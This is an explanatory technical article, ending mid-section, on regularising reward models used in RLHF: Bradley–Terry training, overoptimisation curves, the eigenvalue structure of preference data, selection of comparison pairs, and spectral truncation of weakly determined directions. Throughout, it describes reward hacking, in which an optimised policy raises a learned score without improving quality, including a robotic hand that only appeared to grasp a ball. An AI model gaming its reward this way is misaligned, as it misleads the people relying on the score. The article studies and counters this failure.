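# Regularising reward models against directions that preference data poorly constrains

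## How reward models are trained and how optimisation exposes their errors

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to a prompt and a response. Developers train it on human comparisons to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then train a language model to increase that score. With this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do not have to judge every response the language model produces in training. However, the score is only an estimate. A finite set of comparisons constrains it well for some differences between responses and barely at all for others, so a language model can raise its score by changing its responses in poorly constrained ways, without getting any better. Regularising a reward model means changing how it learns, or what it outputs, so that the poorly constrained part of the score has less influence.

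### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on people's choices between outputs. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. People often disagree about such comparisons. The labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time.

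To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_0$ to response $y_1$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_0) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training then looks for the reward function under which the labellers' actual choices were most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ for the one the labeller turned down, it minimises

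$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss is large for pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin and close to zero for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each pair, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

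The network itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. It reads the prompt and the response and arrives at a last hidden state, a long list of numbers called the feature vector, $\phi(x,y)$. A weight vector $w$, the reward head, turns this into a score by a dot product:

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top}\phi(x,y).$$

Because the reward head is linear, the loss depends on the two feature vectors only through their difference, $w^{\top}\big(\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big)$. The comparisons therefore provide information about $w$ only through the differences between paired responses. If paired responses rarely differ along some direction of feature space, the data determine the weight on that direction only roughly.

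### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler way leaves the language model's weights alone. In best-of-N sampling one draws $N$ responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward:

$$\hat{y} = y_{k}, \qquad k = \arg\max_{i \le N} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the language model as it stood before optimisation. A larger $N$ means a harder search for high scores.

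Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The language model under optimisation, called the policy and written $\pi$, learns to produce responses with high reward, subject to a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge. In practice, developers subtract $\beta$ times that log ratio from each response's score and maximise the result with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and keeps its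 outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward model scores one response too high by $\delta$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability relative to the others by an extra factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. For an error of 1, this factor is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A weaker penalty lets the policy gain more from the reward model's accurate scores, but it also amplifies the errors in the same way.

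KL divergence is also the usual measure of how far optimisation has gone. For best-of-N, most researchers calculate it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 for $N = 1000$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, but the expression grows without limit as $N$ increases. The expression is close enough for long responses, where two samples are seldom identical.

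### How the score comes apart from quality

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, the learned score being optimised, by exploiting its errors rather than improving quality. Overoptimisation is a measured pattern in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward, a stronger measure that stands in for true quality, falls.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the pattern in human ratings. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some were optimised lightly and others heavily. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's score was anti-correlated with human preference. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 wrote long, poor summaries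 full of odd mannerisms, although they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

Each point on such a curve requires new human labels, so measuring how the curve changes with reward model size or the amount of data is expensive. To avoid this cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the ground truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or PPO, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model at every stage.

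One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic in this way. The gold reward is also itself a model's output, and is correct only by definition.

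Averaged over many prompts, the curves are smooth. Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, set the gold reward of the initial policy to zero, and found that two short formulas fitted:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The $\beta$s in these formulas are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL penalty. In each formula, $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls the later loss. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so for a reward model with half the $\beta$ and the same $\alpha$, both the distance to the peak and its height double. At twice the peak distance, the gold reward is back at its starting value. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta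 - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1000$ and only then ran the experiment to $N = 60{,}000$, where the formula still held. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later reproduced the general pattern with openly available models.

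Larger proxy reward models did better. Both best-of-N constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, roughly logarithmically. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering $\beta$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas making four passes over the same 2,000 left it unchanged.

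Policy size and the KL penalty mattered less than one might expect. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The KL penalty did not improve the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, and its effect was similar to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but it is evidence against treating the penalty as a fix for the reward model, since in their experiment it limited how far the policy moved without correcting the reward model's errors.

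### Why the gold reward falls

An imperfect score does not always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-N does no harm at any $N$.

Random noise does some damage, but of a limited kind. Suppose that the proxy is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, as Gao and colleagues show, the average gold reward is

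$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If signal and noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score reflects higher quality, but quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the relation between the two changes in the region that optimisation moves into. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiment to optimisation pushing responses outside the range that the comparisons covered, where the proxy's ranking no longer follows the gold one. This is their interpretation of the $\beta$ term, and they did not test it separately.

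Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern in a newer model. They ran best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on benchmarks that measure whether the final answer is correct and so need no gold model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by $N = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These figures come from a single reward model, but accuracy on GSM8K also fell with the other reward models they tried. The language model is small by the standards of 2026, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in the largest systems. It does rule out the possibility that overoptimisation is an artefact of using one reward model to judge another.

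### Too little information, or the wrong information

A reward model can score a response wrongly because its training comparisons contained too little information about responses of that kind. The score then depends on chance or on extrapolation from dissimilar cases. Adding comparisons of such responses helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) sampled responses from the latest policy, had a gold reward model label them, retrained the proxy reward model and optimised the policy again, for four rounds. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, most clearly when they pooled the comparisons from all rounds, though a small amount remained at the end under every method they tried.

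A score can also be wrong because training reproduced a misleading pattern in the comparisons. If longer answers won most comparisons because they happened to be more informative, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce the error. The labels themselves may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because that was enough to satisfy the people judging it.

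Gold reward experiments cannot reveal a mistake like the one about the hand, because their labels define what is true. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, but random flips only weaken a preference, whereas a mistake that labellers share reverses it. Regularisation can shrink a weight that the comparisons barely constrain without contradicting much of the evidence. But if the comparisons firmly fix a weight at the wrong value, nothing in them distinguishes it from a correct one.

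## Which directions comparisons leave undetermined, and when that matters

One can calculate how tightly a set of comparisons constrains each part of the reward head. The result depends mainly on which responses people compared, rather than on which ones they preferred.

### How firmly the data fix each weight

Write $\Delta_i = \phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$ for the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison $i$, and $p_i = \sigma(w^{\top}\Delta_i)$ for the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's actual choice. The loss for that comparison is $-\log p_i$. Its first and second derivatives with respect to the reward head $w$ are

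$$-(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}.$$

The second derivative is the curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as $w$ moves away from its best value. If the labeller had chosen the other response, $\Delta_i$ would change sign and $p_i$ would become $1-p_i$, but the curvature would stay the same. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the curvature therefore equals the Fisher information, the usual statistical measure of how much the data reveal about a parameter.

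Averaging over $n$ comparisons gives the first matrix below. Leaving out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives the second, the comparison covariance:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses are evenly matched. When their rewards differ by 4, it is about 0.018, so the comparison provides about a fourteenth as much information as one between evenly matched responses. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

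With enough data, the fitted reward head is approximately normally distributed around the true one, with covariance $(nH)^{-1}$. To see what this means for single weights, split the comparison covariance into its eigenvectors, $\Sigma = \sum_j \lambda_j v_j v_j^{\top}$. The eigenvectors $v_j$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the average squared difference between compared responses along $v_j$. If $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 throughout, then $H = \Sigma/4$, and the weight on direction $j$ has variance

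$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_j) \approx \frac{4}{n\lambda_j}.$$

A direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same precision. The formula gives a best case because 1/4 is the largest possible value, and lopsided comparisons make the variance larger.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a version that does not rely on the normal approximation. For a reward that is linear in $d$ fixed features, they showed that with high probability

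$$\sum_j \lambda_j(\hat w_j - w_j)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\epsilon)}{n},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that the bound fails and $C$ depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. The total error shrinks as data accumulate, but the sum counts each weight's error in proportion to its eigenvalue. A large error on a weakly determined direction, one with a small eigenvalue, hardly adds to it. An error on an undetermined direction, where the eigenvalue is zero, adds nothing, so the bound puts no limit on it.

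### Directions with an eigenvalue of zero

Some undetermined directions are harmless. One example is an added reward term $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Like a constant added to every reward, it cancels from every comparison between two responses to the same prompt and does not change which response best-of-N selects. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The term matters only if someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to discard all responses below a fixed threshold.

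Zhu and colleagues give a small example with two responses whose feature vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so the data do not constrain the weight on the first feature. That weight cannot change which response scores higher, because both responses have the same value for that feature. An uncertainty estimate computed from the raw feature vectors would still be enormous, so they subtract a reference vector before measuring uncertainty.

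Other undetermined directions are dangerous because an optimised policy can move along them. If every compared response was in English, for example, the comparisons don't determine how the score should change when a response switches to another language. If the policy makes that switch, its reward depends on a weight that no comparison has constrained. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that, for a related loss, comparisons identify the score gaps between responses that the data-collecting model could produce. There is no such guarantee for other responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the more general problem that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

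### What training leaves in a poorly determined weight

Every gradient in training is a weighted sum of the difference vectors $\Delta_i$. These vectors have no component along an undetermined direction, so plain gradient descent leaves the weight there at its initial value. If the reward head was initialised randomly, the finished model has a random slope along that direction.

The choice of optimiser can change this. Weight decay, which multiplies all weights by slightly less than one at each step, gradually removes the initial value. Adam, which rescales each coordinate's gradient by its recent size, can move the weights in an undetermined direction. Suppose all differences point along $(2,1)$, which leaves $(1,-2)$ undetermined. Adam's first step is roughly along $(1,1)$, which has a component along $(1,-2)$.

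Weakly determined directions receive only a small gradient. Near the minimum, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ reduces the distance to the fitted value $\hat w_j$ by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda_j/4$ per step. With $\eta = 1$, the distance falls by a quarter each step if the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is 1, but takes about 6,900 steps to halve if $\lambda_j$ is 0.0004. Short training therefore leaves the weight in a weakly determined direction near its initial value. Longer training brings it to $\hat w_j$, which minimises the loss but may be large mostly because of chance in the labels.

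The loss may also have no minimum. If some reward head ranks every training pair correctly, which is easy when features outnumber comparisons, doubling its weights always lowers the loss. The weights then grow until training stops, and their final values depend on the optimiser and the stopping time as well as on the data.

### A worked example

Take 10,000 comparisons and two directions of feature space. Along the strong direction the eigenvalue is 1 and the true weight is 1. Along the weak direction the eigenvalue is 0.0004 and the true weight is 0, so moving along it makes a response neither better nor worse. With $p(1-p)$ taken as 1/4, the standard errors of the two fitted weights are

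$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{10{,}000 \times 1}} = 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{4}{10{,}000 \times 0.0004}} = 1.$$

Suppose that training sets the weak weight to 1, one standard error from its true value of 0. Compared responses typically differ by $\sqrt{0.0004} = 0.02$ along the weak direction, so the error changes a typical score difference by 0.02. This moves a predicted probability by at most half a percentage point, from 50% to 50.5%. If the differences are normally distributed, the error reverses the order of about 0.6% of held-out pairs, and people would split almost evenly on those pairs. It would take 40,000 comparisons of this kind to distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 0 by two standard errors. On a validation set of ordinary size, this reward model would have the same accuracy as a perfect one.

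If a policy moves 3 units along the weak direction, it gains 3 points of reward with no gain in quality. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that its responses would beat the originals 95% of the time, but people would be indifferent between them. If the estimated weight had been −1, a policy could gain the same false reward by moving the other way.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
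| Eigenvalue | 1 | 0.0004 |
| True weight | 1 | 0 |
| Standard error of the fitted weight | 0.02 | 1 |
| Typical difference between compared responses | 1 | 0.02 |
| Typical score error on such a difference | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Typical score error after a move of 3 units | 0.06 | 3 |

Errors in many poorly constrained directions add up. If there were 100 such directions, each with a true weight of 0 and an independent error of about 1, the fitted weights would form a vector of length about 10. A policy that moved 3 units along that vector would raise its fitted reward by about 30 points without changing its true reward.

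A 2,500-fold range of eigenvalues is plausible for reward models, which have thousands of features. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. The spectrum fell by several orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. This evidence is indirect because a language model's hidden states on one type of task may vary differently from the feature differences in a reward model's comparisons.

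### When the policy moves further than the data did

The table shows the same score error, 0.02, for both directions on pairs like those in the training data. This holds for every direction. For a new pair with difference $\Delta$, the error in the predicted score difference has variance

$$\sum_j \Delta_j^2 \cdot \frac{4}{n\lambda_j},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference along $v_j$. If the new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the average of $\Delta_j^2$ is $\lambda_j$. The eigenvalue cancels, and each direction contributes $4/n$. A weak direction has an uncertain weight, but responses differ so little along it that the uncertainty does no more damage than any other.

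The cancellation no longer holds after optimisation. If the policy's responses differ from the originals by an average squared distance $m_j$ along direction $j$, that direction contributes $(4/n)(m_j/\lambda_j)$. In the example, $m/\lambda$ is $9/0.0004 = 22{,}500$ for the weak direction and 9 for the strong one. Weakly determined directions are therefore especially harmful only when the policy moves further along them than the compared responses differed.

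Whether a KL penalty prevents such a move depends on where the comparisons came from. Suppose the features of the reference model's responses are normally distributed, with variance $s_j^2$ along direction $j$ and no correlation between directions. The policy that exactly optimises the KL-penalised objective then shifts the mean features by $s_j^2\hat w_j/\beta$ along direction $j$. If each comparison pairs two independent samples from the reference model, $\lambda_j = 2s_j^2$. With $\beta = 1/3$, the policy then moves 1.5 units along the strong direction and 0.0006 along the weak one, so the false weight does no harm.

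Suppose instead that the comparisons came from a different model, whose responses hardly varied along the weak direction, while the reference model's responses have a variance of 1 there. The same penalty now allows a shift of 3 units along that direction. The policy gains 1.5 points of true reward and 3 points of false reward, and two-thirds of its KL divergence comes from moving in a direction unrelated to quality. Moving only along the strong direction, with the same divergence, would have gained 2.6 points of true reward. If the true weak weight were −0.5 rather than 0, the shift along the weak direction would cancel the 1.5-point gain.

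Sampling comparisons from the reference model does not fully protect against errors either, because real features need not be normally distributed. A small eigenvalue can mean that all responses differ slightly, or that a very few differ a great deal. If one response in 45,000 has a trait that places it 3 units along the weak direction, and all others sit at zero, the eigenvalue is again 0.0004. With a false weight of 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the exact solution raises the share of responses with the trait from one in 45,000 to about 99%. The trait would appear less than once on average in 10,000 comparisons, so the normal approximation no longer applies, and the weight may depend on a single label.

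### Type I reward hacking

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) analysed this dependence on a few labels in *Sail into the Headwind*. They use the term Type I reward hacking for cases where optimisation favours a poor response with little coverage in the data because statistical error makes it look better than it is. They studied methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same logistic loss as a reward model but takes $\beta\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ as the reward.

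Their illustration has three possible responses, to which the initial model gives equal probability. The comparisons cover a good response, A, very well but barely cover a bad one, C. If A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, the Bradley–Terry model still gives C a 27% chance of winning a comparison against A. If C appears only once and wins, minimising the loss raises C's score above A's, and nothing else in the data counteracts this.

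Rashidinejad and Tian proved that this failure can occur without extreme conditions. In their construction, rewards lie between 0 and 1, more than half of the sampled responses are optimal, and the best available policy is at a bounded KL divergence from the initial model. With a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%, DPO and several of its variants still earn a reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, whatever the size of the dataset. The factor $1/e$ is roughly the chance that a response expected once in a large dataset appears exactly once.

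The same analysis can be done with eigenvalues. If each response has its own feature, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons pair A with C while the rest pair A with the third response, the comparison covariance has an eigenvalue of 0 for the harmless direction that raises all three scores together, one close to 2, and one of about $1.5\varepsilon$. A single comparison with C among 10,000 makes the last eigenvalue 0.00015, smaller than the weak direction's eigenvalue in the worked example.

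Staying close to the initial model did not prevent the failure, even with χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty on divergence, for $\beta$ up to 1/3. The initial model gives C as much probability as A, regardless of how much information the comparisons contain about each, so a model can favour C without departing far from it. χPO has a guarantee against overoptimisation, but as Rashidinejad and Tian note, the guarantee assumes that the comparisons were sampled from the initial model, and developers often reuse comparisons collected from other models. Zhu and colleagues proved that reward models trained by maximum likelihood can fail similarly in a case where pessimism succeeds.

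A good response with little coverage can also lose its few comparisons by chance, and training then lowers the probability of something the initial model already did well. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type II reward hacking. Lowering the scores of uncertain responses is a natural defence against the Type I error, but it does not fix the Type II error and may make it worse.

### What pairwise losses gain and lose

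Because comparisons constrain some directions poorly, one might instead collect a numerical rating for each response. Lee and colleagues studied when this is better, using several rated responses per prompt. They compared training a model to predict the ratings (a pointwise loss) with training it to predict the differences between ratings for the same prompt (a pairwise loss). They assumed that the true reward is a learnable function plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, such as a tendency for raters to give low marks on difficult questions.

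The pairwise loss removes the prompt-only term before fitting. With the pointwise loss, the model has to fit that term with features meant for something else, which biases the weights. Lee and colleagues' error bound for the pointwise method includes error from this bias that more data will not remove, while the bound for the pairwise method does not.

The pairwise loss cancels any reward term that depends only on the prompt, but it also discards information from differences between prompts. If responses to the same prompt rarely differ in length, for example, comparing them leaves the weight on length poorly determined. The pointwise loss can still learn that weight if length varies enough between prompts. Lee and colleagues simulated 200 prompts with eight responses each and made informative differences within a prompt rare. The pointwise method chose better responses when there was no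 prompt-only term, but the pairwise method overtook it as that term grew.

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on real text, using 1,000 prompts, responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and ratings from three open reward models. The features were fixed hidden states, so only the linear head was trained. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, the pairwise method had a significantly smaller shortfall in reward under all three sets of ratings. At 512 responses per prompt, the shortfall was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% smaller. Their theory uses squared error, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss. Human preference data usually contain far fewer than 64 responses per prompt, so the setting in which pairing was clearly better is unusual.

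Comparing responses to different prompts could recover some of the lost information. Shen and colleagues found that such comparisons usually helped reward models learn more from the same number of labels. The labels in that experiment came from a reward model, which scores responses to all prompts on one scale. It is less clear whether people can make such comparisons, for example between a good poem and a good proof.

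### Choosing pairs that differ along weak directions

The most direct remedy for a weakly determined direction is to compare responses that differ along it. In the worked example, the 10,000 comparisons contribute $n\lambda/4 = 1$ unit of information about the weak weight. One comparison between evenly matched responses that differ by one unit along the weak direction contributes 1/4. Adding 100 such comparisons brings the total to 26 and cuts the standard error from 1 to about 0.2. Reaching the same precision with ordinary comparisons alone would take 260,000 in total.

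Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference $\Delta$ is covered least by past comparisons. This is the pair with the largest $\Delta^{\top}(\Sigma + cI)^{-1}\Delta$, where $c$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. Shen and colleagues also account for the probability that each response is preferred, since a large feature difference is of little use if everyone agrees which response is better. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, picks the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so doubling a tiny eigenvalue increases it as much as doubling a large one.

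The experiments compared D-optimal selection with other ways of choosing pairs, using two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness and responses from three open language models. A gold reward model supplied the labels. D-optimal selection gave the most accurate rankings and the highest gold reward under best-of-500, and its results varied less between runs. The best-of-500 result is evidence from actual optimisation, but only at one value of $N$, so it does not show whether better-chosen comparisons delay the point at which gold reward starts to fall.

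Not every weak direction deserves more labels. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out which ones matter for a policy trained with DPO. They proved upper and lower bounds on how far the policy falls short of the best one, and up to constants both are equal to

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_D$ is the comparison covariance for the chosen way of sampling pairs, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse with the undetermined directions left out. The matrix $I$ measures how much the best policy's responses vary along each direction. When both matrices have the same eigenvectors, the trace is a sum of ratios, each the policy's variation along a direction divided by the data's variation along it, in the same form as $m_j/\lambda_j$. A small eigenvalue of $\Sigma_D$ therefore adds to the trace only where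 the policy varies. If each comparison differed by one unit along a single direction, the best plan would divide the labels among directions in proportion to the square root of the policy's variation along each.

The best policy is unknown before training, so Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place. In simulations, this worked almost as well as using the best policy itself. A rule that favoured responses the reference model often produces did badly and improved little with more labels. This is a reason for caution about the ordinary practice of sampling two responses from the current model and comparing them.

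They then trained language models on the chosen pairs. With GPT-2-large writing film reviews and only 175 comparisons, their selection gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than an arbitrary choice of pairs. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and half or more of a pool of 160,800 human comparisons, their selection had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1. The baseline in both tests was an arbitrary selection, which is not hard to beat.

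The remedy is limited by the responses available to compare. Han and colleagues point out that if all the candidates for a prompt are near-duplicates, no number of comparisons will determine the missing directions. It is also limited because nobody knows in advance how far optimisation will move the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi deal with this through iterated training, which adds comparisons in regions the policy has already reached.

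Label quality also matters more when comparisons are targeted. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers labels from a language model whose judgements differ systematically from people's. Those differences may balance out over an ordinary sample of pairs, but they can persist when the selected pairs concentrate on a few directions. If the judge favoured the weak trait by half a point per unit, the hundred extra comparisons in the example would move the fitted weight most of the way to 0.5, and its small standard error would make the mistake look well supported.

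### When training changes the features

The calculations so far treat the features as fixed. This is exact for the reward head of a finished network, because the head is linear. *HARVE* (2026), a method for making reward models harder to fool, relies on this linearity to reduce their sensitivity to a chosen direction by editing only the reward head. But developers usually train the layers below the head as well, which changes the features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and fix the features only to make the theory tractable. Shen and colleagues apply the linear formulas to the last layer as a heuristic, and conjecture that this works because a language model's representations are already close to the desired features.

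The curvature calculation extends to the whole network if the feature difference is replaced with the gradient of the score difference with respect to all the parameters, as Han and colleagues do in their general theory. Each comparison supplies one gradient vector, so 100,000 comparisons can determine at most 100,000 directions in a space of perhaps billions. Nearly every direction is undetermined in this sense. The approximation is only local, since the gradients change as the parameters move.

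Training can also change the size of an eigenvalue without changing any score. Suppose the network multiplies the weak feature by 50 and divides its weight by 50. The eigenvalue rises from 0.0004 to 1 and the policy's move grows to 150 units, but the false reward is still 3 points and the ratio $m/\lambda$ is still 22,500. A small eigenvalue is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the features, so a method that treats directions differently according to their eigenvalues depends on the scale that training happened to produce.

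Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, give one of the few analyses in which the features are learned. In their model, the true reward depends on a single hidden direction of a normally distributed input. A two-layer network first learns that direction and then, with the first layer frozen, fits its output weights by ridge regression. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a constant fraction of the neurons learn the hidden direction. The second stage is then a linear problem, much like fitting a reward head. Even then, a small average error on the reference model's outputs does not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation weights high-scoring outputs exponentially more. Their network learns from noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons, and it learns the features before the output weights, whereas reward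 models usually learn both together.

The linear analysis cannot show distinctions that the features leave out. If the network maps a correct proof and a confident but wrong one to the same feature vector, every reward head gives them the same score, however large the eigenvalues are.

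## Truncating and shrinking weakly determined directions

Before training any policy, developers can compute the eigenvalues of the comparison covariance to find the directions in which the reward head is unreliable. Spectral truncation sets the weights along those directions to zero, while ridge regression and early stopping shrink them by an amount that depends on the eigenvalue.

### Spectral truncation step by step

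The procedure starts from a trained reward model and leaves every layer below the reward head unchanged.

1. Run the model on both responses in every comparison and store the feature differences $\Delta_i$.
2. Compute the comparison covariance $\Sigma$ and its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.
3. Choose a cut-off and keep the $k$ directions whose eigenvalues exceed it.
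4. Project the reward head onto those directions: $w_k = \sum_{j \le k} v_j v_j^{\top} w$.
5. Refit the $k$ remaining weights on the comparisons, holding the others at zero.

With a squared loss, refitting the kept weights would change nothing, because the best weight along each eigenvector does not depend on the others. The Bradley–Terry loss gives each comparison its own factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the weights do affect one another, and the kept ones change when the rest are removed. Refitting also restores the overall scale of the rewards. The policy that exactly optimises the KL-penalised objective depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through $r/\beta$, so scaling down the reward head has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. Without the refit, an experimenter could mistake that effect for a benefit of removing the right directions.

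### Choosing the cut-off

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by the directions in which they vary most. The usual rule is to keep enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 99%. In the two-direction example, the strong direction alone covers 99.96%, so this rule drops the weak one. It would do so even with 10 million comparisons, when the standard error of the weak weight would be only about 0.03 and there would be no reason to discard that direction.

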